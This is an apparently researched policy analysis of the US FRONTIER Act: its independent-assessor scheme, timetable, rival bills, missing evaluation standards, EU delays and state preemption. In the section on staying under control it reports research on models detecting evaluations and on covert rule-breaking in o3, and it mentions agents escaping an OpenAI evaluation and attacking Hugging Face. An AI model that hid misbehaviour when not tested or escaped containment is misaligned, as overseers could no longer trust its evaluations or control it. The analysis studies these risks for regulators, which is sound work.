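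An IVO must report at least every six months, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that answer. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report again within seven days. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

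The IVO measures the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards strong enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In rough terms, a model passes if

expected benefits > probability of disaster × harm from disaster.

Suppose a model is expected to produce $5 billion in benefits but could cause an epidemic that kills one million people. If the IVO values each life at $13 million, close to the figure federal agencies use in cost-benefit studies, the epidemic would cause $13 trillion in harm. The model fails if the chance of the epidemic is 1 in 1,000, because the expected loss is $13 billion, but passes if the chance is 1 in 10,000, which lowers the expected loss to $1.3 billion. Nobody has the data to tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has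 never happened, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite results.

The test also becomes easier to pass as a model becomes more useful. With $50 billion in benefits, the same model would pass at either probability, although the danger to the public would be no smaller. Those benefits may go mostly to customers and shareholders, while other people bear much of the risk. Congress could instead set a maximum probability of disaster. Assessors would still have to estimate each model's probability, but a profitable model would not be allowed a higher one.

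It is also unclear what happens when a developer fails to meet the standards. Section 5 requires the developer to hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its recommendations, but does not expressly require the developer to carry them out. The under secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might refer to developers or only to IVOs. If the phrase covers only IVOs, a developer could reject the recommendations and accept the bad publicity, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order. Congress could make the corrections compulsory by adding one sentence to the bill.

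### Who supplies the content

Congress would write very little of the technical content itself, and the bill does not require NIST or a consensus body to write a standard.

| Step | What the company is measured against | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | A list of topics | Congress |
| Framework | Minimum requirements | The under secretary |
| Thresholds inside the framework | Levels of dangerous ability | The developer |
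| Annual audit | The developer's own framework | The developer |
| IVO assessment | "Acceptable levels" of mitigation | Congress |
| Methods of the assessment | Benchmarks and metrics | The IVO, with the under secretary's approval |
| Incident report | Four kinds of incident | Congress, though "loss of control" is left open |

The under secretary could settle much of what the bill leaves open by naming particular standards in her rules, or she could copy the bill's list of topics and leave the rest to the companies. The law's strictness would therefore depend heavily on who held the office and how much evidence she had.

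### A timetable from 1 March 2027

If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the main dates would be these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Duty to publish reports on new models apparently begins |
| 28 August 2027 | Rules due on frameworks, IVO licenses and significant modifications; the channel for incident reports must be open |
| 1 January 2028 | The under secretary's first annual report to Congress due |
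| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have a framework in force, an auditor under contract and a registration on file |
| One year after the first usable IVO license | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |

The 180-day deadline for the rules would be hard to meet. The secretary would first have to appoint the under secretary, who would then have to complete three notice-and-comment rulemakings at once. If the under secretary met the deadline, developers would have about six months to make their frameworks comply. If not, their frameworks would still be due on 1 March 2028, even though developers wouldn't know the minimum requirements.

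Larkspur would have to put its framework into effect and hire its first auditor by the same date. At first, the auditor would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The bill sets no deadline for the first audit report, which could well arrive in late 2028.

IVO assessments would come later still. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO by one year after the under secretary licenses one with room for a client. If she granted that license on 1 December 2027, they would have until 1 December 2028, and the first assessment might arrive around 1 June 2029, 27 months after enactment, compared with 22 months for the electricity standards. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, so an under secretary who disliked the system could postpone assessments indefinitely by granting none. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which the department must do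 the assessments itself.

### Criticism and the sponsors' answers

The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but told Roll Call that the draft "falls short of the framework necessary to keep Americans safe". Much of his complaint was that the federal duties were too weak to justify displacing state laws, so it would apply less to a bill that left stricter state laws in place.

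The sponsors had presented the June text as a draft for comment, and Trahan said it would create accountability "without smothering American innovation". They addressed some of the criticism in the FRONTIER Act, which shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, created a public register of large developers and added the emergency power. But the new bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections and raised the size at which a company needs an IVO. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still wanted more. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI auditing, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but also wanted improvements, according to Capitol Releases, a site that archives congressional statements.

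Industry had the opposite worry. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", which he said could expose trade secrets and private records. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection by letting developers impose confidentiality rules on IVOs and redact what they publish, and by exempting the assessments from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the tiers, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

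A deeper problem with the IVO model is that the developer would choose and pay its own assessor. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top grades to mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. Only a few companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so losing one client could ruin an assessor.

The bill has several protections against this. The under secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office must report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. An IVO must also lose its license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. That gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. But if only two or three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to revoke a license because doing so could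 leave a major developer without one.

The bill would weaken the other usual check on careless auditors, the fear of lawsuits. People harmed in a disaster could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is defensible, because a single billion-dollar claim could bankrupt an assessor and few firms would enter the business without protection. Congress could still protect assessors by capping damages for gross negligence instead of ruling them out.

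### Trahan's November revision

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan published a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

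The July text already requires large developers to send the under secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but it does not expressly require them to disclose how much of their research is done by AI systems. A company could report that it had found no catastrophic risk while a model was doing most of the work on its successor. A specific disclosure duty would give officials earlier warning, but useful audits would require companies and auditors to agree on how to measure a model's share of the research.

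### How the other proposals differ

Many other members have proposed standards, tests or reporting duties, often under similar names. Some of these proposals are only outlines.

| Proposal | Text | Support | Whether its standards bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | None published by mid-November, as far as is known | Bipartisan | Unknown |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Introduced bill | Bipartisan | Testing is compulsory; standards would come later |
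| Warner's SAFE AI Act | Proposal within a policy framework | Democratic | Not specified for the tests |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed bill | Democratic | No stated duty to follow them |
| Cantwell's framework | Policy framework | Democratic | Incident reporting would be compulsory |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline | Outline, probably followed by a December draft | Bipartisan | Most duties after 18 months, if that draft is theirs |

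The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft had the most powerful backers. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is Senate majority leader until January, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, promised "commonsense guardrails", and people familiar with the talks thought the draft was the only realistic chance of passing a safety law before the midterms, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Congress passed no such law before the midterms, and Crowell & Moring did not include the bill in its 18 November list of frontier-safety proposals.

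Under an AI accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar sponsored in 2023, companies would have certified their own compliance with federal standards for the highest-impact systems. It is not known whether the new draft revives that bill. The separate Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators from both parties revived in February, would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

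Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) would have the Energy Department test models instead of licensing private assessors. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them. The department would use the results to help develop standards and licensing procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would also have to propose options for government control, possibly including nationalization, if the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely. In a September letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the senators told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their approach avoids having companies pay their own examiners, and it collects evidence before anyone writes a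 standard. But the government would need enough skilled staff to test every leading model.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed his SAFE AI Act in July. It would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, and would ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls. It appears to be different from the early December discussion draft of the same name. That draft probably grew out of an outline by Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They announced the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) on 19 November, the day Trahan published her summary.

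Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, which is separate from his American AI Security Act, concerns the organizations that use AI agents more than the companies that build them. Under the bill, NIST would write and maintain standards for using agents securely, with several layers of protection in case one fails. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would require developers to report incidents promptly, including dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe self-improvement. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers those two only if they also fit one of its four kinds of incident.

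In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act that includes a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senator released draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including testing requirement* (2026). The draft is unrelated to the similarly named Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

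Two other proposals would give examiners more power than the FRONTIER Act. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants developers to prove that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define an AI company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Amodei's November outline would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" and require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Evaluators working there daily would be more likely to notice a dangerous change between the six-monthly reports, but they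 might also grow close to the people they evaluate.

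## Whether agreed standards for frontier AI exist yet

An under secretary for AI security writing rules under the FRONTIER Act in late 2026 would find established technical standards to cite for protecting a company's computers and organizing its work, and partial agreement on how to report incidents. She would find no agreed test for whether a model is too dangerous to release or whether it will stay under its developer's control.

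| Part of a safety law | Main documents in late 2026 | Could an inspector fail a company on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | ISO/IEC 27001, NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, on its general security |
| Management systems | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | Yes, on its procedures |
| Incident reporting | EU code of practice, OECD framework | Yes for late reports, less easily for incidents it decided not to report |
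| Dangerous-capability tests | Draft NIST AI 800-2, NAAIMES practices | No, because there is no agreed pass mark |
| Staying under control | Research papers | No |

### Security and management

ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, and SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, predate today's frontier models. Auditors routinely check organizations against them. Both cover access controls, encryption and monitoring, which also help protect model weights, but neither specifies how much protection a company needs if a foreign intelligence service wants to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the policy research institute RAND, proposes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. An agency could adopt those levels, but they did not come from a consensus process.

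Security standards for AI agents are at an earlier stage. In April, NIST (2026) presented slides describing work on identifying agents and authorizing their actions. It was still "exploring approaches" and planned to provide practical guidelines.

Companies can already obtain certificates for their management of AI. Anthropic was certified under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, though that standard covers a company's procedures, not what its models can do. A newer European standard, EN 18286, has much the same limit. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and it applies to "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and law enforcement. (CEN and CENELEC are the European standards bodies that wrote it.)

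### The EU code of practice and companies' own frameworks

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an agreed rulebook for frontier developers. It helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

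Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a risk framework, test their models, secure the weights and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. They must consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, subject to review by the Commission, so two companies could both follow the code and accept different levels of risk.

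The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It would therefore have to report the theft of a model's weights within five days under the code and within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could easily choose between these deadlines, but it would be harder to agree on what counts as a loss of control, which the FRONTIER Act leaves undefined. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework that lists 29 kinds of information about an incident. Using it would make reports easier to compare once companies had decided to file them.

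Developers' own frameworks also have much in common. METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that most set capability thresholds, describe tests for them, and list safeguards the company will add when a model reaches a threshold. A standards body could start from this outline, but it would still have to agree on the thresholds and on tests good enough to show when a model had crossed them.

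### Tests of dangerous capabilities

CAISI already tests models. NIST slides (2026) list evaluations of general skills, such as software engineering and mathematics, and national-security evaluations in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. But no standard yet sets out how to run these tests or what result is acceptable.

CAISI has started drafting guidance, called NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models, which are tests that software can run and mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments by 31 March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University researchers urged NIST to consider their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability matters because an agent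 that behaves safely in one run may not do so in the next.

Governments have made some progress together. After CAISI hosted an international network of AI-testing bodies in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations. The network's best-practice document, published in July by NAAIMES (2026), shows how narrow that consensus is. It leaves out

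- how evaluators should build their tests;
- how they should interpret the results;
- red-team testing of a model's safeguards;
- evaluations of agents that use tools or carry out long tasks.

A frontier safety law would need all four. It couldn't set a pass mark without rules for interpreting results, and red-teaming is needed to find out whether the safeguards hold against a determined user. OpenAI was evaluating agents when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. For agent evaluations, NAAIMES refers readers to other guidance, including on how to configure the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent.

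Better statistics would solve part of the problem. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 8 percentage points here. The model's true score could plausibly be between 72 and 88 percent, so an inspector could not tell whether it exceeded a legal limit of 85 percent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and separate the sources of variation in the scores, which would let evaluators report the uncertainty more accurately. But no statistical method can make a multiple-choice virology quiz measure whether someone could actually produce a virus.

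In July, NIST also launched an evaluation program that uses blind test data to keep models from learning the answers in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program starts with models that interpret images as well as text, so it will not soon provide tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Where the measurements break down

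METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned in May that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The tests are therefore unreliable for the most capable models, which a safety law would most need to measure. In June METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they were not robust.

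Even below 16 hours, the numbers depend on how METR analyzes the data. In March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent. If a law had banned the release of models with a horizon above 10 hours, a model measured at 12 hours in February could have dropped to 9.6 and become legal without any change to the model. A regulator could avoid this by specifying the version of the test in advance, as agencies do when they incorporate a standard by reference, but it would then have to keep using a method that the test's designers had abandoned or go through another rulemaking.

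Benchmarks can also contain simple mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard way to compare coding models. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed in February and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests make models look weaker than they are, while exposure in training makes them look stronger, so adding a few points would not correct the scores.

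Outsiders who might catch such errors often lack the access they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When assessors do see private information, the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish. Congress could fix this without waiting for better science by creating a right to inspect records, which doesn't require a benchmark. The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions would provide some of that access.

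### Evidence that a model will stay under control

A capability test is meant to measure what a model can do. To show that a model will stay under control, a developer would need evidence of what it will do when it could misbehave and nobody is testing it. That evidence is hard to get if the model can detect tests.

Some models can tell when they are being evaluated. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to judge which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. The models tested are now more than a year old, and later ones may well do better.

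Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and the researchers could not say exactly how much.

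A standards body could not responsibly set a pass mark on such evidence, but it could write design standards for containment, such as limits on an agent's network access, logs the agent cannot alter, and human approval for dangerous actions. An inspector can check those without knowing the model's goals. Meeting these standards would reduce the damage a misbehaving model could do but would not prove that the model will behave safely.

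### Europe's late standards

The EU shows what can happen when a law takes effect before its standards are ready. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The law sets general requirements and leaves the details to harmonized standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The EU has made product-safety law this way since 1985, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

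CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. In May 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, the European Commission asked them for standards, with a first deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two bodies reported "significant delays" (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, 2025), and in April 2025 they said the work would extend into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). In June 2025 the Commission nevertheless issued a new request for standards on ten subjects, due ten weeks later, on 31 August.

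In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The new target was the last quarter of 2026, but the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August, so even on the accelerated plan, companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

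In its Digital Omnibus package of 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, they would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dropped that condition and set fixed dates. Duties for uses such as hiring begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a one-year delay.

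EN 18286 became the first finished standard in July 2026, more than three years after the original request. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity standard only reached public consultation in May 2026, more than eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists it for publication in January 2027. The logging standard went to consultation 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists it for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes as long to approve the logging standard as it took to approve EN 18286, companies will have about three months to adapt before their duties begin.

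### How far the missing standards caused the delay

The official record lists the late standards as a cause of the delay, but never as the only one. The preamble to the 2026 regulation also lists governments' delays in setting up national authorities and the late arrival of guidance and "common specifications" meant to help companies. The Commission shares the responsibility because it can write common specifications itself when standards bodies miss a deadline. When it announced the proposal, it cited member states' failure to implement the law and companies' need for time, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

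Politics also contributed to the delay. The Commission had promised to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, and business groups wanted the high-risk rules postponed. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) linked the delay to that pressure in its headline. Consumer and civil-society groups opposed the delay. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

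The Commission's first proposal tied the starting date to the standards, which is the best evidence that they mattered. But the proposal also set final deadlines that would have applied even if the standards never arrived, and the regulation kept only those deadlines. Late standards were therefore a cause of the delay, and probably a major one, but they also gave the Commission a good argument for a delay that many companies wanted anyway. The regulation does not show how much each factor contributed, so a more exact answer would be guesswork.

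### Whether measurement or the legal duty should come first

People who want Congress to wait can see Europe as a warning. A company can comply with the AI Act without a harmonized standard, but it has to work out what the Act's general wording requires and defend its interpretation. According to the 2026 regulation, this made compliance more burdensome than expected. A frontier law that required a "safe" result on tests nobody trusts would have the same problem. It might also do harm if developers trained their models to pass a bad test and officials took the scores as proof of safety.

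The opposite view is that companies and standards bodies write serious standards only when a legal duty is coming. Some evidence from Europe supports this too. The joint committee was formed two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and it took its exceptional measures ten months before the August 2026 date. ISO did publish ISO/IEC 42001 without a law requiring it, but that standard covers management, the part companies can agree on without limiting what their models do. Even with a legal duty coming, however, the committee missed two deadlines, and postponing the duties removed some of the pressure.

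The EU's treatment of frontier models is better evidence for acting early, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 without any harmonized standards and have stayed in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the Omnibus did not postpone them. Experts had written the code of practice in about ten months, missing their deadline by ten weeks. Because it was written so quickly, the code is vague and leaves much of the measurement to companies. It also does not give them the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonized standard.

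Each view is right about different parts of a law. Congress could require security, management procedures and incident reports now, because inspectors can already check most of them. It could also require developers to run dangerous-capability tests and disclose the methods, results and margins of error, but wait to set pass marks until the tests improve. Disclosure would give NIST the data it needs to improve them. For loss of control, containment duties could begin early, but officials would have to rely on their own judgment to assess the model itself for some time.

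When a private body is late with its standards, an agency can issue temporary ones only if it has them ready. The EU's common specifications were such a substitute, but the Commission did not have them ready when the standards were late. The Commerce Department would need its own deadline for publishing interim rules, and the staff to start drafting them while the standards bodies were still working.

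## State laws, party control and the chances of passage

Some states already regulate the parts of AI safety that inspectors can check today, such as published safety plans and incident reports. A federal bill on the same subjects has to specify whether the state rules stay in force, and disagreement over that question may stop the bill even if its safety duties have broad support.

Technology companies mostly want relief from state rules, so preemption is the main thing a sponsor can offer them in return for audits and reporting duties. The White House and many Republicans also want preemption, but many Democrats and safety groups refuse to trade a strict state law for a weaker federal one. A bill needs votes from both parties to reach 60 in the Senate, and a clause that satisfies the companies tends to lose Democrats, while one that protects state law tends to lose Republicans. Preemption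 without federal duties has little support. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Trump's order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act gives way where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court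 ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The threat of a lawsuit can thus change a state's law even if no court upholds the legal theory behind it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have the same basic design as the FRONTIER Act. Both focus on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

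| Law | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
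| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency and accountability duties for developers of the largest models | 1 January 2027 under the state's default rule, unless the text sets another date |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires an outside audit. An early version of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

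Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner. In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named all three laws as the targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause.

### Three preemption clauses and one audit rule

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the FRONTIER Act they introduced in July, and Trahan's November outline treat state law in three different ways. For example, a state might require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor twice a year to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Larkspur AI, the invented company with $600 million in revenue last year, would have to comply. The FRONTIER Act would require only a yearly check that Larkspur had followed its own framework.

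| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's outline of 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of a model | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three subject areas | Those less protective than the federal law |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | No end date reported |
| The state audit rule | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Survives if it counts as more protective |

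The June draft would have left states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI models. A state audit requirement would probably have been preempted, even if the state argued that the audit concerned only the decision to release a model, because an auditor who judges a developer's safeguards is examining development. The state could have enforced the requirement again after three years. The sponsors wrote that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Roll Call found that the bill did not distinguish this from preempting them. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, also concluded that the clause could preempt all three. The sponsors' document is better evidence of their intent than the Washington Examiner's report that the draft would not override the laws.

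The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers only risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their rules for the businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. The clause covers the audit rule, so Larkspur could ignore it.

The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. It could mean obligations that a state creates after Congress acts, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors clearly intend the second meaning, since they name SB 53 as a target and the clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws. California would surely argue for the first. Judges often hesitate to override state law when the wording is unclear, and the sponsors could avoid the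 lawsuit by deleting "new".

The clause also protects companies that the rest of the act does not regulate. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. A start-up that trained a specialized biology model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the federal threshold, would have no federal safety duties, and no state could require it to audit or report on the model's catastrophic risks.

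The act could also leave periods when neither state nor federal duties apply, because its preemption section has no delayed start date but many of the federal duties do. If the president signed the act on 1 March 2027 and courts accepted the sponsors' reading, California would lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, while the federal requirement would begin a year later. State incident reporting would also stop at once, although the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to open its own channel. Congress could avoid both gaps by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

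California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the clause covers developers' reports, not their employees' complaints. They would matter more, since the FRONTIER Act has none.

Under Trahan's November outline, the hypothetical audit rule ought to survive for Larkspur, because two audits a year of whether safeguards are adequate protect the public more than one audit of whether the company followed its own plan. It would be harder to judge a state law that was stricter than federal law in one way and weaker in another, such as one that required audits every three months but let auditors see only public documents. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide such cases, and the outline's promise of "floor preemption" does not settle it. Congress addressed a similar question in consumer finance in 2010, when it let states give consumers greater protection than federal law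 and allowed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to determine whether a particular state law was inconsistent with federal law. An AI law could give that job to the under secretary for AI security, though one hostile to regulation might find very few state laws protective enough.

### The arguments for one national rule

At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued that states may define AI products differently and that their rules may conflict. He cited online-safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might leave some states.

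That warning is a weak argument against frontier safety laws, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the duties in California and New York. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Very few of those could concern catastrophic risk, so preempting only frontier laws would leave nearly all state AI laws in place.

The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws generally, so it gives almost no indication of the cost of asking a few large developers to publish safety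 plans.

Incident reporting provides a better argument for uniformity. A developer trying to contain a runaway agent might have to file separate reports with California, New York and the Commerce Department, each with its own deadlines and definitions. But states could address this problem without broader preemption by accepting a common federal reporting system. SB 53 already lets California's emergency-services office accept one that is at least as strict as the state's own, and other states could do the same.

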